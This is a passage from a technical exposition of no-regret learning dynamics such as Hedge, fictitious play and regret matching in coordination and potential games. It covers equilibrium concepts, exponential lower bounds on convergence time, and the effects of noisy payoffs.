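A player who knows T in advance can choose the learning rate that makes the two terms equal. The regret is then at most 2√(T log m) for the linear update and S√(T log m / 2) for Hedge. With two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, these bounds are 167 and 118, or less than 0.02 per round. If the rate stays fixed while T grows, however, the last term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on average regret never falls below ε for the linear update or ηS²/8 for Hedge.

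The proof makes no assumption about where the payoffs come from. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses them each round after seeing the player's strategy. This generality makes the result useful, but the bound alone cannot distinguish coordination games, where the strategies converge, from Matching Pennies, where they do not.

### What follows in any game

Suppose a referee picks one of the T rounds at random and draws each player's action from the strategies in use in that round. A player who follows the referee earns (1/T) Σ_t r^t on average. A player who instead commits to action a earns (1/T) Σ_t q^t(a). Committing to a therefore gains the player at most their regret divided by T. This is why the time-averaged joint play of no-regret players approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria in every game, as stated in the first section.

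The set of coarse correlated equilibria contains more than Nash equilibria, and the no-regret property alone does not rule out any of them. In *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, Monnot and Piliouras prove that for every coarse correlated equilibrium, there are no-regret rules whose joint play converges to it on average. The players cycle through a fixed list of action combinations in which each combination appears as often as the equilibrium requires. A player who sees anyone depart from the list switches permanently to a standard no-regret rule. While everyone follows the list, no player can do better in the long run by committing to one action. After a departure, the standard rule ensures that the player's average regret still goes to zero.

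Players can satisfy the no-regret condition without ever settling on one action. Suppose a game pays both players 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and both choose the first action in odd rounds and the second in even rounds. Over T rounds, each player earns T. Either fixed action would have matched the partner only half the time and earned T/2, so each player's regret is −T/2, far lower than the condition requires.

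The stricter kind of regret, which considers replacing one action with another only on the rounds where the player used the first, doesn't rule out alternating play. *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* explains that if all players minimise this regret, average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no such replacement improves a player's payoff. The alternating players already satisfy this condition, because every such replacement would turn matches into misses.

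Averaging each player's strategy separately does not help either. If the players in High/Low alternate between High-High and Low-Low, each chooses High half the time. Against a partner who independently plays High with probability 1/2, High has an expected payoff of 1/2 and Low has 1/4, so the pair of average strategies is not a Nash equilibrium. It gives each player an expected payoff of 3/8, half their average payoff from alternating.

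Having no regret does guarantee a minimum average payoff. In High/Low, if a partner plays High in a fraction p of the rounds, the better fixed action earns the larger of p and (1 − p)/2 per round, which is never below 1/3. Any no-regret player therefore averages at least 1/3 in the long run. But 1/3 is only the payoff of the mixed equilibrium, the worst of the three. From almost every starting point, multiplicative weights leads to an equilibrium worth 1/2 or 1.

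### A load-balancing game

The gap between coarse correlated and Nash equilibria can be very large. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, point to a load-balancing game whose correlated equilibria are exponentially worse than any mixed Nash equilibrium. Each player puts a job on one of n machines, and the player's cost is the load on that machine. The social cost is the load on the fullest machine.

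Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) show in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* that the social cost can exceed the optimum by a factor of order √n under no-regret play, compared with order log n / log log n in the worst Nash equilibrium. They attribute the difference to how cost is measured. A no-regret player keeps its own average load low, but the social cost is the load on the fullest machine, which can be a different machine with different players each round.

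For example, in a game with 100 players and 100 machines, suppose that ten players chosen at random share one random machine each round, and the other 90 each get a machine to themselves. A player is in the crowd one round in ten, so its average load is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If it always used the same machine instead, it would find 0.99 other players there on average, for a load of 1.99, so no player gains by committing to one machine. A player who knew its assigned machine in advance wouldn't gain by switching either, because it would expect a load of 1.9 there and about 1.99 on any other machine. This is therefore a correlated equilibrium in which the fullest machine always has a load of 10, although a load of 1 is possible. If the 100 players instead choose machines independently and uniformly, which is a mixed Nash equilibrium, the fullest machine has a load of a little over 4 on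 average.

Multiplicative weights avoids such outcomes. As the previous section described, it leads to pure equilibria in almost all congestion games, and with equal numbers of players and machines, a pure equilibrium puts one player on each machine. The difference comes from how the multiplicative rule moves near a mixed equilibrium. The no-regret property cannot explain it, because the rotating crowd has that property too.

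The size of the gap depends on the game and on the measure of cost. Blum and colleagues prove that when social cost is the sum of the players' costs, no-regret play in congestion games with linear costs has at most 2.5 times the optimal social cost, the same bound as for Nash equilibria. Monnot and Piliouras find that in two-player games with two actions each, the worst coarse correlated equilibrium costs at most twice as much as the worst Nash equilibrium, but the ratio can be arbitrarily large if one player has a third action. They show that the gap closes in congestion games with many small players, under mild conditions on the costs. Nearly all the probability then falls on outcomes in which few players could gain much by switching.

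### A regret proof of convergence

Chastain and colleagues offered a proof that goes directly from regret to convergence. In their game, the players are genes and the actions are alleles, the variants of a gene. The payoff of each combination of alleles is its fitness, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is the selection strength s, which measures how much fitness varies. An allele's mixability, its average fitness over the partners it meets, is the action value q. They describe their Corollary 4 as an easy proof of convergence "with mixability playing the role of regret". In the terms used here, however, mixability is a payoff, and regret is a difference between two sums of mixabilities.

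The proof applies the bound for the linear update to both genes and adds the results. After correction of a misprinted sign, it establishes that for every action a of player 1 and b of player 2,

2 Σ_t U(x^t) ≥ Σ_t [q_1^t(a) + q_2^t(b)] − s Σ_t [|q_1^t(a)| + |q_2^t(b)|] − (log m_1 + log m_2)/s,

where m_1 and m_2 are the numbers of alleles. Dividing by T and letting T grow removes the last term but leaves the one before it. The average payoff is thus at least the average value of the two best fixed actions, minus at most s. A learner could shrink this remainder by lowering its learning rate, but s is a property of the fitness table, so here the remainder is fixed. It is small when selection is weak.

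Chastain and colleagues conclude from this inequality that the dynamics converge to the pair of alleles with the highest cumulative mixability. This does not follow, because the inequality compares sums over time, and the players who alternate between two matches easily satisfy it. The proof also never uses the players' shared payoff. The same steps would therefore prove convergence in Matching Pennies, whose payoffs also lie between −1 and 1, but the strategies do not converge there. Their Corollary 5, on randomly perturbed payoffs, relies on the same inference.

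The strategies still converge for two genes whose frequencies follow this update, by the ascent argument and the theorem of Losert and Akin. But the limit can maximise cumulative mixability without maximising payoff. In the High/Low run that starts at 0.30, both players mostly play Low, so Low and Low have the highest cumulative mixability. The run converges to Low-Low, although High-High has twice the payoff. Some starting points lead to a mixed equilibrium rather than a single pair of alleles.

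Meir and Parkes (2026), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, revise the result. They state it for fitness itself, on the original scale from 1 − s to 1 + s, and allow the two genes to be correlated. Over T generations, the population's average fitness is at least

(average fitness of any fixed allele) − s² − (log m)/T.

With s = 0.01 and two alleles, the two subtracted terms are equal after about 7,000 generations and sum to 0.0002, or 1% of the fitness range. Before about 35 generations the bound is trivial, because log 2/T alone exceeds that range.

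Meir and Parkes question what this adds. If the population converges to any Nash equilibrium, no allele does better than the current mixture, so average regret vanishes. Vanishing regret therefore guarantees no more fitness than an arbitrary Nash equilibrium does, and the outcome can be as bad as the worst local maximum of the fitness table. They reverse the order of the argument in Corollary 4 and derive vanishing regret from convergence, which biologists had already proved under weak selection.

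### Two implications that do hold

If we already know that the strategies x^t converge to some x\*, and every player's regret grows more slowly than T, then x\* is a Nash equilibrium. Action values are continuous in the strategies, so q_i^t(a) tends to its value at x\*, and the payoff received, r_i^t, tends to player i's payoff at x\*. Their averages over time tend to the same limits. The average of q_i^t(a) − r_i^t is at most the regret divided by T, which tends to zero, so no action is worth more at x\* than player i already gets. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter proof. Average play tends both to a coarse correlated equilibrium and to a distribution in which the players act independently, and a coarse correlated equilibrium with independent players is a Nash equilibrium.

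The other implication runs from the rising common value to regret, and it gives a much stronger bound than the general one. For Hedge at a fixed rate, start from the update in logarithms:

log(x^{t+1}(a) / x^t(a)) = ηq^t(a) − log Z^t.

Averaging both sides over the actions with probabilities x^t gives −KL(x^t ‖ x^{t+1}) = ηr^t − log Z^t. Subtracting this from the line above removes Z^t, and summing over the rounds gives

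Σ_t (q^t(a) − r^t) = (1/η) · [log(x^{T+1}(a) / x^1(a)) + Σ_t KL(x^t ‖ x^{t+1})].

This formula is exact and holds in any game. If the player starts from an even mixture, the logarithm is at most log m for every action and at least zero for some action, since the probabilities cannot all have fallen. The regret therefore lies between (1/η) Σ_t KL(x^t ‖ x^{t+1}) and the same sum plus (log m)/η, so under this rule it measures how much the player has moved.

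In the two-bin cycle at η = 10, the players jump back and forth between 0.145 and 0.855. Each jump has a KL divergence of 1.26, so the formula gives a regret of about 0.126 per round. The payoffs give the same figure, since each player loses 0.876 per round on the cycle but would have lost an average of 0.75 by always choosing either bin. So if the learning rate is too high, the regret of Hedge players who share a payoff can grow in proportion to T, as the general bound allows.

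Below the threshold 4/S, the rising common value stops this. Player i's gain from moving alone in round t is the sum of the two KL divergences between its old and new strategies, divided by η. The term that the round adds to the player's regret, KL(x^t ‖ x^{t+1})/η, is at most this solo gain. Let G^t be the two players' solo gains in round t added together. By Pinsker's inequality, G^t ≥ (4/η)(δ_1² + δ_2²), and the cross term can lower U by at most S(δ_1² + δ_2²), which is at most (ηS/4) · G^t. Therefore

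U(x^{t+1}) − U(x^t) ≥ (1 − ηS/4) · G^t.

U can rise by no more than S over the whole run, so the solo gains add up to at most S/(1 − ηS/4). For a player who starts from an even mixture, the regret never exceeds

(log m)/η + S/(1 − ηS/4),

no matter how many rounds they play. With m = 2, S = 1 and η = 1, this is 0.693 + 1.333, or about 2.03. After 1,000 rounds the general bound for Hedge at the same rate is about 126. When both players in High/Low start at 1/2 with η = 1, each player's total regret levels off at about 0.85, well inside the bound.

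With more players, the ascent condition η ≤ 1/L from the section on Hedge ensures that U rises by at least half of the summed solo gains, so the same steps bound the regret by (log m)/η + 2S. For the linear update, the regret also stays bounded whenever the players converge to a strict equilibrium, because the probability of every other action then shrinks geometrically. The term proportional to s in Corollary 4 is therefore very loose for such runs.

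Bounded regret does not prove convergence, even for Hedge. It bounds only the sum of the squared steps, so the strategies can still drift, as they can under the linear update. It also does not bound how long players take to reach an equilibrium, because an action that is far behind on its running total can be the better choice for many rounds before it causes any regret.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved a similar result in 2022 for optimistic multiplicative weights, the variant that uses the latest payoff as a forecast of the next. Their Theorem 4.6 states that if every player in a potential game uses it at a sufficiently small rate, each player's regret stays below a constant. They first bound the total squared movement by the total rise in the potential. Then they use a property of optimistic rules, which limits a player's regret to

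α + β · (sum of squared changes in its action values) − γ · (sum of squared changes in its strategy),

where α, β and γ do not depend on T. The action values change only when the other players move, so once the total movement is bounded, the regret is too.

The calculation for plain Hedge shows that the constant regret bound does not depend on the forecasts. For ordinary gradient descent in potential games, Anagnostides and colleagues use the bounded movement to derive only a regret bound of order √T. Counting solo gains improves this bound to a constant, because a player's regret is also at most a starting term plus their solo gains, and the potential limits the sum of those gains.

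### Why the argument for zero-sum games fails

In a two-player zero-sum game, regret alone does lead to a Nash equilibrium, at least on average. The payoffs that the players receive cancel when we add their regrets. Write x̄ and ȳ for the two players' average strategies over the T rounds and u_1 for player 1's payoff. Then

Reg_1 + Reg_2 = T · [max_a u_1(a, ȳ) − min_b u_1(x̄, b)].

The bracket is the total that the two players could gain by deviating from their average strategies (x̄, ȳ), so it is never negative, and it goes to zero if both players have vanishing average regret. The pair then approaches a Nash equilibrium. *The Multiplicative Weights Update method* uses a version of this argument to compute approximate solutions. With payoffs between 0 and 1, ten actions and an opponent who always plays a best reply, about 920 rounds are enough to get within 0.1 of the game's value.

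In a coordination game the payoffs received add up instead of cancelling:

Reg_1 + Reg_2 = T · [max_a u(a, ȳ) + max_b u(x̄, b)] − 2 Σ_t U(x^t).

Players who coordinate well over time can make the sum of their regrets very negative. For the two players who alternate between matches, the sum is T/2 + T/2 − 2T = −T. Together they earn much more than any pair of fixed actions would have earned against the average strategies, so small or negative regret is weak evidence about whether those averages are in equilibrium.

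Because of the same difference, a newer argument about the strategies themselves does not apply to coordination games. Anagnostides and colleagues sum the three-term bound over all players. At a small enough learning rate, the negative last term outweighs the middle one, so the sum of regrets is at most a constant minus a multiple of the total squared movement. If the sum of regrets is never negative, this movement is at most a constant. Their Proposition 3.2 lists games where the sum is never negative, including two-player zero-sum games, networks of such games, and games that are strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. In a coordination game the sum can fall as low as −T, and the inequality then allows the total squared movement to grow in proportion to T.

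Weighting the players' regrets differently does not repair the argument, because both alternating players have a regret of −T/2 and so every sum with positive weights is negative. Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, use a weighted sum in place of the plain one to extend the method to harmonic games, in which any player's incentive to move towards an outcome comes with another player's incentive to leave it. They describe the analyses of potential and harmonic games as drastically different.

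Plain Hedge at a fixed rate is an exception, since the exact formula shows that its regret is never negative in any game. That is not enough for convergence, because plain Hedge lacks the negative term that the argument needs. In Matching Pennies, its strategies still move away from the equilibrium. In coordination games, the bound on total movement has to come from the rising common value.

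## How long convergence takes

None of the convergence proofs above bounds the number of rounds. Near a strict equilibrium, play converges exponentially fast. But even with only two players, the number of rounds Hedge takes to get that close can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

### The last stretch

Suppose any player who deviates alone from a strict equilibrium loses at least g. Close to the equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action earns at least about g more than any other, so each round of Hedge multiplies the probability of every other action by about exp(−ηg) or less. This advantage persists because all players shift probability toward their equilibrium actions, which keeps play close to the equilibrium.

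*Exponentially Fast Convergence to (Strict) Equilibrium via Hedging* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2016) turns this argument into a theorem for any finite game with a strict equilibrium. If play starts close enough to the equilibrium, its distance from it after t rounds is at most C · exp(−g × the sum of the learning rates so far). The size of the game affects only the constant C.

In High/Low, g is 1 at High-High. If both players start with probability 0.90 on High and use Hedge with η = 1, each player's probability of Low falls from 0.100 to 0.045, 0.018, 0.007, 0.003 and 0.001 over the first five rounds, and is below one in a million after twelve. At Low-Low, g is only 1/2, so the same reduction in the probability of High takes about twice as long.

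Larger learning rates speed up convergence without limit, which Cohen and colleagues call "fairly surprising". At η = 10, one round near High-High divides the probability of Low by about 22,000. Large rates do not cause overshooting here, as they do near a mixed equilibrium, because every player is moving towards a corner and cannot pass it. A rate that shrinks over time slows convergence. With η = 1/√t, the learning rates of the first 100 rounds add up to 18.6, compared with 100 for a constant rate of 1.

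Starting close to a mixed equilibrium also slows convergence, but not by much. If both players in High/Low put probability 1/3 + d on High, with d small, Hedge at η = 1 multiplies d by about 4/3 each round. Growing d from one millionth to 0.1 takes about 40 rounds, and starting a thousand times closer adds only 24 more.

### Small steps far from equilibrium

Hedge's running totals cause much longer delays. The rising common value limits the sum of the squared steps, so within order 1/ε² rounds there is one in which no player moves by more than ε. For Hedge and the rest of the FTRL family, such a small step does not imply an approximate equilibrium.

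Anagnostides and colleagues show this in their 2026 paper with a single player whose payoffs change. For a long time the first of two actions pays 1 and the second pays 0, and then the payoffs swap. With Hedge at η = 0.1 and 200 rounds before the swap, the probability of the second action falls to about two in a billion. In the next round the player could gain almost 1 by switching, but that probability rises by only about 10% of its value. The player needs another 200 rounds before the two actions are equally likely again. Anagnostides and colleagues call such a state a spurious fixed point.

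Projected gradient ascent adds η times the action values to the player's current probabilities, then moves to the nearest valid strategy. After the same 200 rounds, the player chooses the first action with certainty. Once the payoffs swap, the probability of that action falls by 5 percentage points a round and reaches 50% after ten rounds, however long the first phase lasted.

For this rule a small step does imply a nearly optimal strategy. Let x be the strategy before the step, x′ the strategy after it and q the action values. Since x′ is the valid point nearest to x + ηq, every strategy y satisfies (x + ηq − x′) · (y − x′) ≤ 0. Rearranging, and using the fact that two strategies are at most √2 apart, gives

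q · (y − x′) ≤ √2 · ‖x′ − x‖ / η.

The left side is what the player could still gain against the values it has just seen. If all the players take small steps, those values barely change, so the profile is close to a Nash equilibrium. In 2022, Anagnostides and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to mirror descent, the family of rules that trade off the latest payoffs against the distance from the current strategy. They proved that with a suitable smooth penalty, the players in a potential game reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within O(1/ε²) rounds.

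Hedge at a constant rate is also mirror descent, with KL divergence as the distance, but the slope of its entropy penalty is unbounded as a probability approaches zero. The 2022 paper notes that this kind of argument does not appear to work for such a penalty, and the 2026 lower bound shows that the conclusion itself can fail for Hedge.

### A spiral of payoffs

The lower bound uses a coordination game whose payoffs wind inwards. The version with four actions each is as follows:

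| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

From the 3 in the top left corner, the row player can gain 1 by moving to row 4. The column player can then gain 1 by moving to column 4, then the row player can gain 1 by moving to row 2, and so on up to the 9. At each cell before the 9, exactly one player can gain by moving, and only by switching to one particular action. If the players take turns choosing best replies to each other's current action, they reach the 9 in six moves.

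Players take far longer to converge if they respond to running totals of payoffs. Fictitious play is the easiest example. Suppose both players start with their first action, and a player switches only when another action has a strictly higher total.

| Payoff | Next action on the path | How far its total is behind on arrival | Rounds at this payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Row 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Column 4 | 3 | 4 |
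| 5 | Row 2 | 20 | 21 |
| 6 | Column 2 | 125 | 126 |
| 7 | Row 3 | 882 | 883 |
| 8 | Column 3 | 7,063 | 7,064 |

The players first reach the 9 in round 8,100. They take this long because column 3 earns nothing until the row player starts using row 3, while the column player's other actions earn payoffs. When the players reach the 8, column 3's total payoff is 7,063 below column 2's. Column 3 then earns 9 a round and column 2 earns 8, so the gap shrinks by 1 each round.

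The deficit at each payoff is roughly the total payoff the players have earned before reaching it. If T_k is the number of rounds at payoff k, then T_k is about the sum of ℓ · T_ℓ over all earlier payoffs ℓ. This makes T_k about k times T_(k−1), so T_k grows like a factorial.

Hedge follows the same path once the deficits are large. An action whose total is G behind the best action's has a probability of at most exp(−ηG), which is about two in a billion when G is 20 and η is 1. However, the start has to be chosen to produce this path. From an even mixture, Hedge at η = 1 avoids the spiral. Row 3 and column 2 do best in the first round, column 3 is only 1.5 behind column 2, and after about ten rounds the players are almost certain to receive the payoff of 9.

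Anagnostides and colleagues therefore add one row and one column of heavy losses. They choose the entries so that, against a partner who mixes evenly, the first action breaks even and every other action loses at least γ/m, where γ is a large number and m is the number of actions. After one round, both players put almost all their probability on their first actions. The other actions start with so little probability that the players also spend a long time at the beginning of the spiral.

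The proof divides the run into periods, one for each payoff k. In each period, one player keeps probability at least 1 − 1/(4m) on a single action while the other shifts from its previous action to the next one. Hedge always gives some probability to every action, so the proof must also show that the players can't skip part of the path. With a learning rate of t^(−α), a player takes on the order of t^α rounds to shift its probability once the next action's total payoff has caught up. The partner's following action is behind by an amount proportional to t, so it can't catch up before the shift is complete.

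The lengths of the periods then satisfy

T_k + T_(k−1) ≥ ½ · Σ (ℓ − 2) · T_ℓ, with ℓ running from 4 to k − 2.

This is weaker than the rule for fictitious play, because the players' small probabilities on other actions reduce the deficits slightly, but it still forces factorial growth. Throughout these periods, at least one player can gain 1/(8m) or more by deviating. A player partway through a shift can gain by finishing it, and once it has nearly finished, its partner can gain by moving on.

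### What the lower bound covers

By the theorem, two players with m actions each can need at least 2^(c · m log m) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε ≤ 1/(8m). The bound holds for learning rates of t^(−α) with 0 ≤ α < 1, including a constant rate of 1 (α = 0) and the schedules that shrink like 1/√t to guarantee vanishing regret. The players start from an even mixture, the usual choice, and may update simultaneously or take turns.

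The theorem applies to Hedge and every other FTRL rule whose penalty treats all actions alike, including the one with a squared Euclidean penalty. That rule differs from projected gradient ascent only in that it projects the running total of payoffs, while gradient ascent projects a step from the current strategy. In the example with the swapped payoffs, the Euclidean FTRL rule would not change its strategy for the first 190 rounds after the swap.

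The heavy losses make the payoff range S enormous, so a learning rate of 1 is far above 4/S, the limit within which the common value is guaranteed to rise, and the delay could be blamed on the rate. Anagnostides and colleagues also describe a version with all payoffs between −1 and 1, which replaces the single row and column of heavy losses with many rows and columns of moderate ones. In this version S is 2, so a rate of 1 is within the limit and the common value rises in every round, but the wait is still exponentially long. The game is larger, with at least on the order of m³ added actions, so the exponent grows at best like the cube root of the total number of actions, up to logarithmic factors.

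Slow convergence reduces the players' payoffs less than the number of rounds suggests. In the 4×4 example, they earn 8 per round for 7,064 of the first 8,099 rounds, when the maximum is 9. In a large spiral, though, even the period halfway along, when they earn about half the maximum, is exponentially long.

### An upper bound for lazy players

In the same paper, Anagnostides and colleagues prove an upper bound on convergence time when players take turns and ignore small improvements. Each player runs a no-regret rule in the background. On its turn, a player switches to the rule's recommendation only if this would raise its payoff by at least ε against the others' current strategies. These dynamics, which the paper calls ε-lazy, reach a 2ε-Nash equilibrium within exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds in any potential game.

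The proof uses two lemmas. The first shows that each change of strategy raises the potential by at least ε, so there are at most R/ε changes, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the potential.

The second lemma bounds the time between changes. Suppose nobody has changed strategy since round T_k (here the round of the k-th change) and some player could still gain more than 2ε. That player has rejected every recommendation since then, so each was worth less than ε more than its current strategy. The recommendations therefore fall short of the best available strategy by more than ε per round, which adds to the regret of the background rule. Earlier good performance can offset this, but only by an amount proportional to T_k. A no-regret rule cannot keep accumulating regret at a constant rate, so it must eventually recommend something that the player accepts. This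 gives

T_(k+1) ≤ T_k · (1 + P/ε),

where P depends on the game's payoffs. Each wait can thus be a fixed multiple of all the time before it, and in the spiral that is what happens.

Multiplying over all the changes gives a bound of order (1 + P/ε)^(R/ε). If R is 1, ε is 0.1 and payoffs differ by at most 1, there are at most ten changes, and each can multiply the elapsed time by about 22, so the bound is 22¹⁰, or more than 26 trillion times the starting period. The exponent in the theorem is slightly loose for small ε, since the product equals exp((R/ε) · log(1 + P/ε)), whose exponent grows like (1/ε) log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². If payoffs are scaled so that the highest is 1, one step along the spiral raises the payoff by about 1/(2m). With ε of that order, the exponent is of order m log m, the same as in the lower bound.

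### Fictitious play and regret matching

The spiral first appeared in work on fictitious play. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, proved that with n actions per player, two players who start at the outer end need at least on the order of 4ⁿ · ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ rounds, however they break ties. For ten actions, that expression is about 1.4 billion, while the table has 100 entries. If the players start at a random cell, the lower bound on the expected number of rounds is smaller by a factor of n², the number of cells.

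With many players, fictitious play can be slower still. Anagnostides and colleagues consider n players with two actions each. The action combinations are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and when one player switches actions, play moves along an edge. They use a path called a snake, in which two corners are neighbours only if one directly follows the other on the path. The payoff at each corner on the path is its position in the sequence, and the payoff at every other corner is 0. As in the spiral, only one player at a time can gain by switching, and no single switch can skip part of the path. A four-player snake runs through 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 0110, 0111, 0011 and 1011, with payoffs from 1 to 8.

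The players spend at least (k − 1)! rounds at payoff k, so the four players spend at least 720 rounds at payoff 7 in a game with 16 combinations. An n-dimensional cube has snakes that visit a constant fraction of its 2ⁿ corners, so the total number of rounds is at least (c·2ⁿ)! for some constant c > 0. This is doubly exponential in the number of players, while trying every combination would take only 2ⁿ rounds. If the payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound applies when ε is about 1/2ⁿ.

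Regret matching offers a cleaner test of whether memory causes slow convergence. It plays each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, ignoring actions whose regret is negative. The variant RM+ differs only in resetting negative regrets to zero after every round. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that this change makes an exponential difference. On a spiral like the one above, plain regret matching needs at least m^(cm) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to reach a 1/(2m)-Nash equilibrium. In any potential game whose payoffs vary by at most 1, RM+ with lazy, alternating updates reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium within 1 + (mR)²/ε⁴ rounds. For m = 10 actions, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million rounds.

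Under RM+, when a player who could gain more than ε updates, the potential rises by at least ε² divided by the sum of that player's regrets. The no-regret property keeps this sum below m√t after t rounds. The total rise over T rounds is therefore at least ε²√T/m, and it cannot exceed R, so T is at most (mR)²/ε⁴. If the sum of regrets could grow in proportion to t, the same calculation would only give an exponential bound. Multiplying the regrets by a constant slightly below 1 after every round keeps their sum bounded, which reduces the number of rounds to order 1/ε².

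Plain regret matching also has the no-regret property, so in these games its average play gets within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium in order 1/ε² rounds. However, it takes at least exp(c/ε) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium. The delay occurs because when an action with a large negative regret becomes the best reply, regret matching gives it no probability until its regret is positive again, whereas RM+ starts using it almost immediately.

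### Many players and typical games

It is not known whether Hedge with small steps can also be doubly exponentially slow with many players. The snake works for fictitious play because the players use one action each and never see the payoffs further along the path. Hedge players who mix put some probability on many corners at once, so their action values contain information about later parts of the snake. Anagnostides and colleagues describe hiding the path from such players as the main difficulty. The exponential lower bound for two players does not answer the question, since two actions per player are too few to build the two-player spiral.

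Even less is known about typical games. The lower bounds concern payoff tables designed to be slow, and without the added losses Hedge gets through the 4×4 spiral in about ten rounds. The slow cases do have positive volume, however, unlike the symmetric starts that lead two Hedge players into a cycle. For any fixed number of rounds, the strategies depend continuously on the payoffs and the starting point, so a slow game stays slow, for nearly the same accuracy, after any sufficiently small change to its payoffs or start. The theorems do not give the volume of the slow cases, which could be tiny.

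Results on speed near the equilibrium cannot fill this gap. Panageas and colleagues mention earlier work showing that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges fast in "regular" potential games, whose equilibria satisfy a non-degeneracy condition. Strict equilibria always satisfy it, and the spiral in their own paper has a single equilibrium, which is strict. A game can thus meet the condition for fast convergence and still take exponentially many rounds under the discrete rule. A useful theorem about typical games, such as those with randomly drawn payoffs, would have to bound the time before the players get close to an equilibrium.

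## Noisy and altered payoffs

So far, the players have observed the exact expected value of every action and received identical payoffs. Real players usually have less precise information. Their payoffs may vary at random from round to round, or they may learn only how their actions did against the actions the others drew. Their interests may also differ slightly. Random variation mostly affects which equilibrium the players reach. Lasting differences between their payoffs can also remove equilibria, and in some games even tiny differences bring back cycles.

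### Random payoffs in every round

In Corollary 5 of their 2012 paper, Chastain and colleagues claim that a population with noisy fitness converges to the same equilibrium as it would without the noise. Each combination of alleles has an average fitness of 1 + sΔ, with Δ between −1 and 1. In each generation, its actual fitness is this average plus a random term with mean zero, independent of earlier generations. The term never exceeds s(1 − |Δ|) in size, so fitness stays between 1 − s and 1 + s.

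In the proof, Corollary 4 still applies because the noisy fitness values stay within the same limits as before. By the law of large numbers, the noise in each combination averages out to zero, so it drops out of the long-run average that the chosen pair of alleles maximises.

The first step carries over the flaw in Corollary 4, which bounds sums over time but does not show whether the strategies converge. The second step adds another flaw, because the sums contain the partner's allele frequencies, which the noise changes. Averaging removes the random term but leaves the frequencies of the noisy run, which can be quite different from those of the noiseless run.

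In High/Low, noise can change which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose ε = 1, both players start with probability 0.34 on High, and Low-Low pays 0 or 1 with equal probability in each round instead of always paying 1/2. Without noise, they would converge to High-High. If Low-Low pays 1 in the first two rounds, the probability of High falls to 0.29 and then 0.24. If it pays 0 in both, the probability rises to 0.41 and then 0.49. Play can end at High-High or Low-Low, each with positive probability.

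The linear update also has a bias against variable payoffs. Suppose the partner has only one action, and the player chooses between a, which always pays 0.5, and b, which pays 0.01 or 1 with equal probability. Action b pays more on average, 0.505, and the noise is within Chastain and colleagues' limits. At ε = 0.1, one good and one bad round multiply the weight of b by 1.1 × 1.001 = 1.1011, while two rounds multiply the weight of a by 1.05² = 1.1025. Over many rounds the player therefore ends up choosing a, so the corollary is false as stated.

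The bias arises because the weights multiply, and the logarithm of 1 + εq is a concave function of q. In effect, the linear update subtracts about ε/2 times the variance from an action's value. Here that reduction is 0.012, which exceeds b's advantage of 0.005. Hedge adds up payoffs in its exponent, so it has no such bias and would choose b.

Both problems shrink with the learning rate. Near the boundary between two basins, a player's distance from the boundary grows by a factor of 1 plus a multiple of ε each round, while the noise adds a random change of order ε. Before the growth takes over, these changes add up to a shift of order √ε, so only starting points within about that distance of the boundary are at real risk of ending at the wrong equilibrium. Under weak selection, the corollary's conclusion therefore probably holds for most starting points, as long as no payoff gap that matters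 is as small as s.

### Learning rates that shrink

Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2017) prove in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* that if players use Hedge with a learning rate that falls over time, the strategies themselves converge in most potential games, despite the noise. In each round, every player draws an action and then sees, with random error, what each of its own actions would have paid against the actions the others drew. The errors have mean zero given the history, and the chance that the squared error exceeds z falls at least as fast as 1/z^q for some q > 2.

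The learning rate in round n is proportional to 1/n^β, with β above 1/q and at most 1. In a generic potential game, meaning one where small payoff changes neither create nor destroy equilibria, the strategies then converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1. If the limit is pure and β is below 1, the probability that a player gives its equilibrium action after n rounds is at least

1 − b · exp(−c · n^(1−β)),

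for some positive constants b and c. Less extreme errors allow a slower decline in the learning rate, and so faster convergence. With Gaussian errors, any β above 0 works.

In the proof, Cohen and colleagues compare the noisy run with the replicator differential equation. As the learning rate falls, each round counts for less and the errors average out over more rounds, so the run follows the equation more and more closely. The potential rises along every solution of the equation, and a generic game has finitely many rest points, so the run settles at one of them. A separate argument rules out rest points that are not equilibria. If the noise pushes the strategies in every direction, the limit is also pure with probability 1.

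The theorem does not say which equilibrium the players reach. Early payoff errors can still carry them across a basin boundary, so results about a particular equilibrium hold only with some probability. In their 2016 paper on Hedge, Cohen and colleagues study strict equilibria of finite games. They assume that the errors have mean zero and bounded variance, and that the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. If play starts close enough to the equilibrium and the rates are small enough, it converges there with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The published version, *Hedging under uncertainty* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2017), emphasises that the variance can be arbitrarily high.

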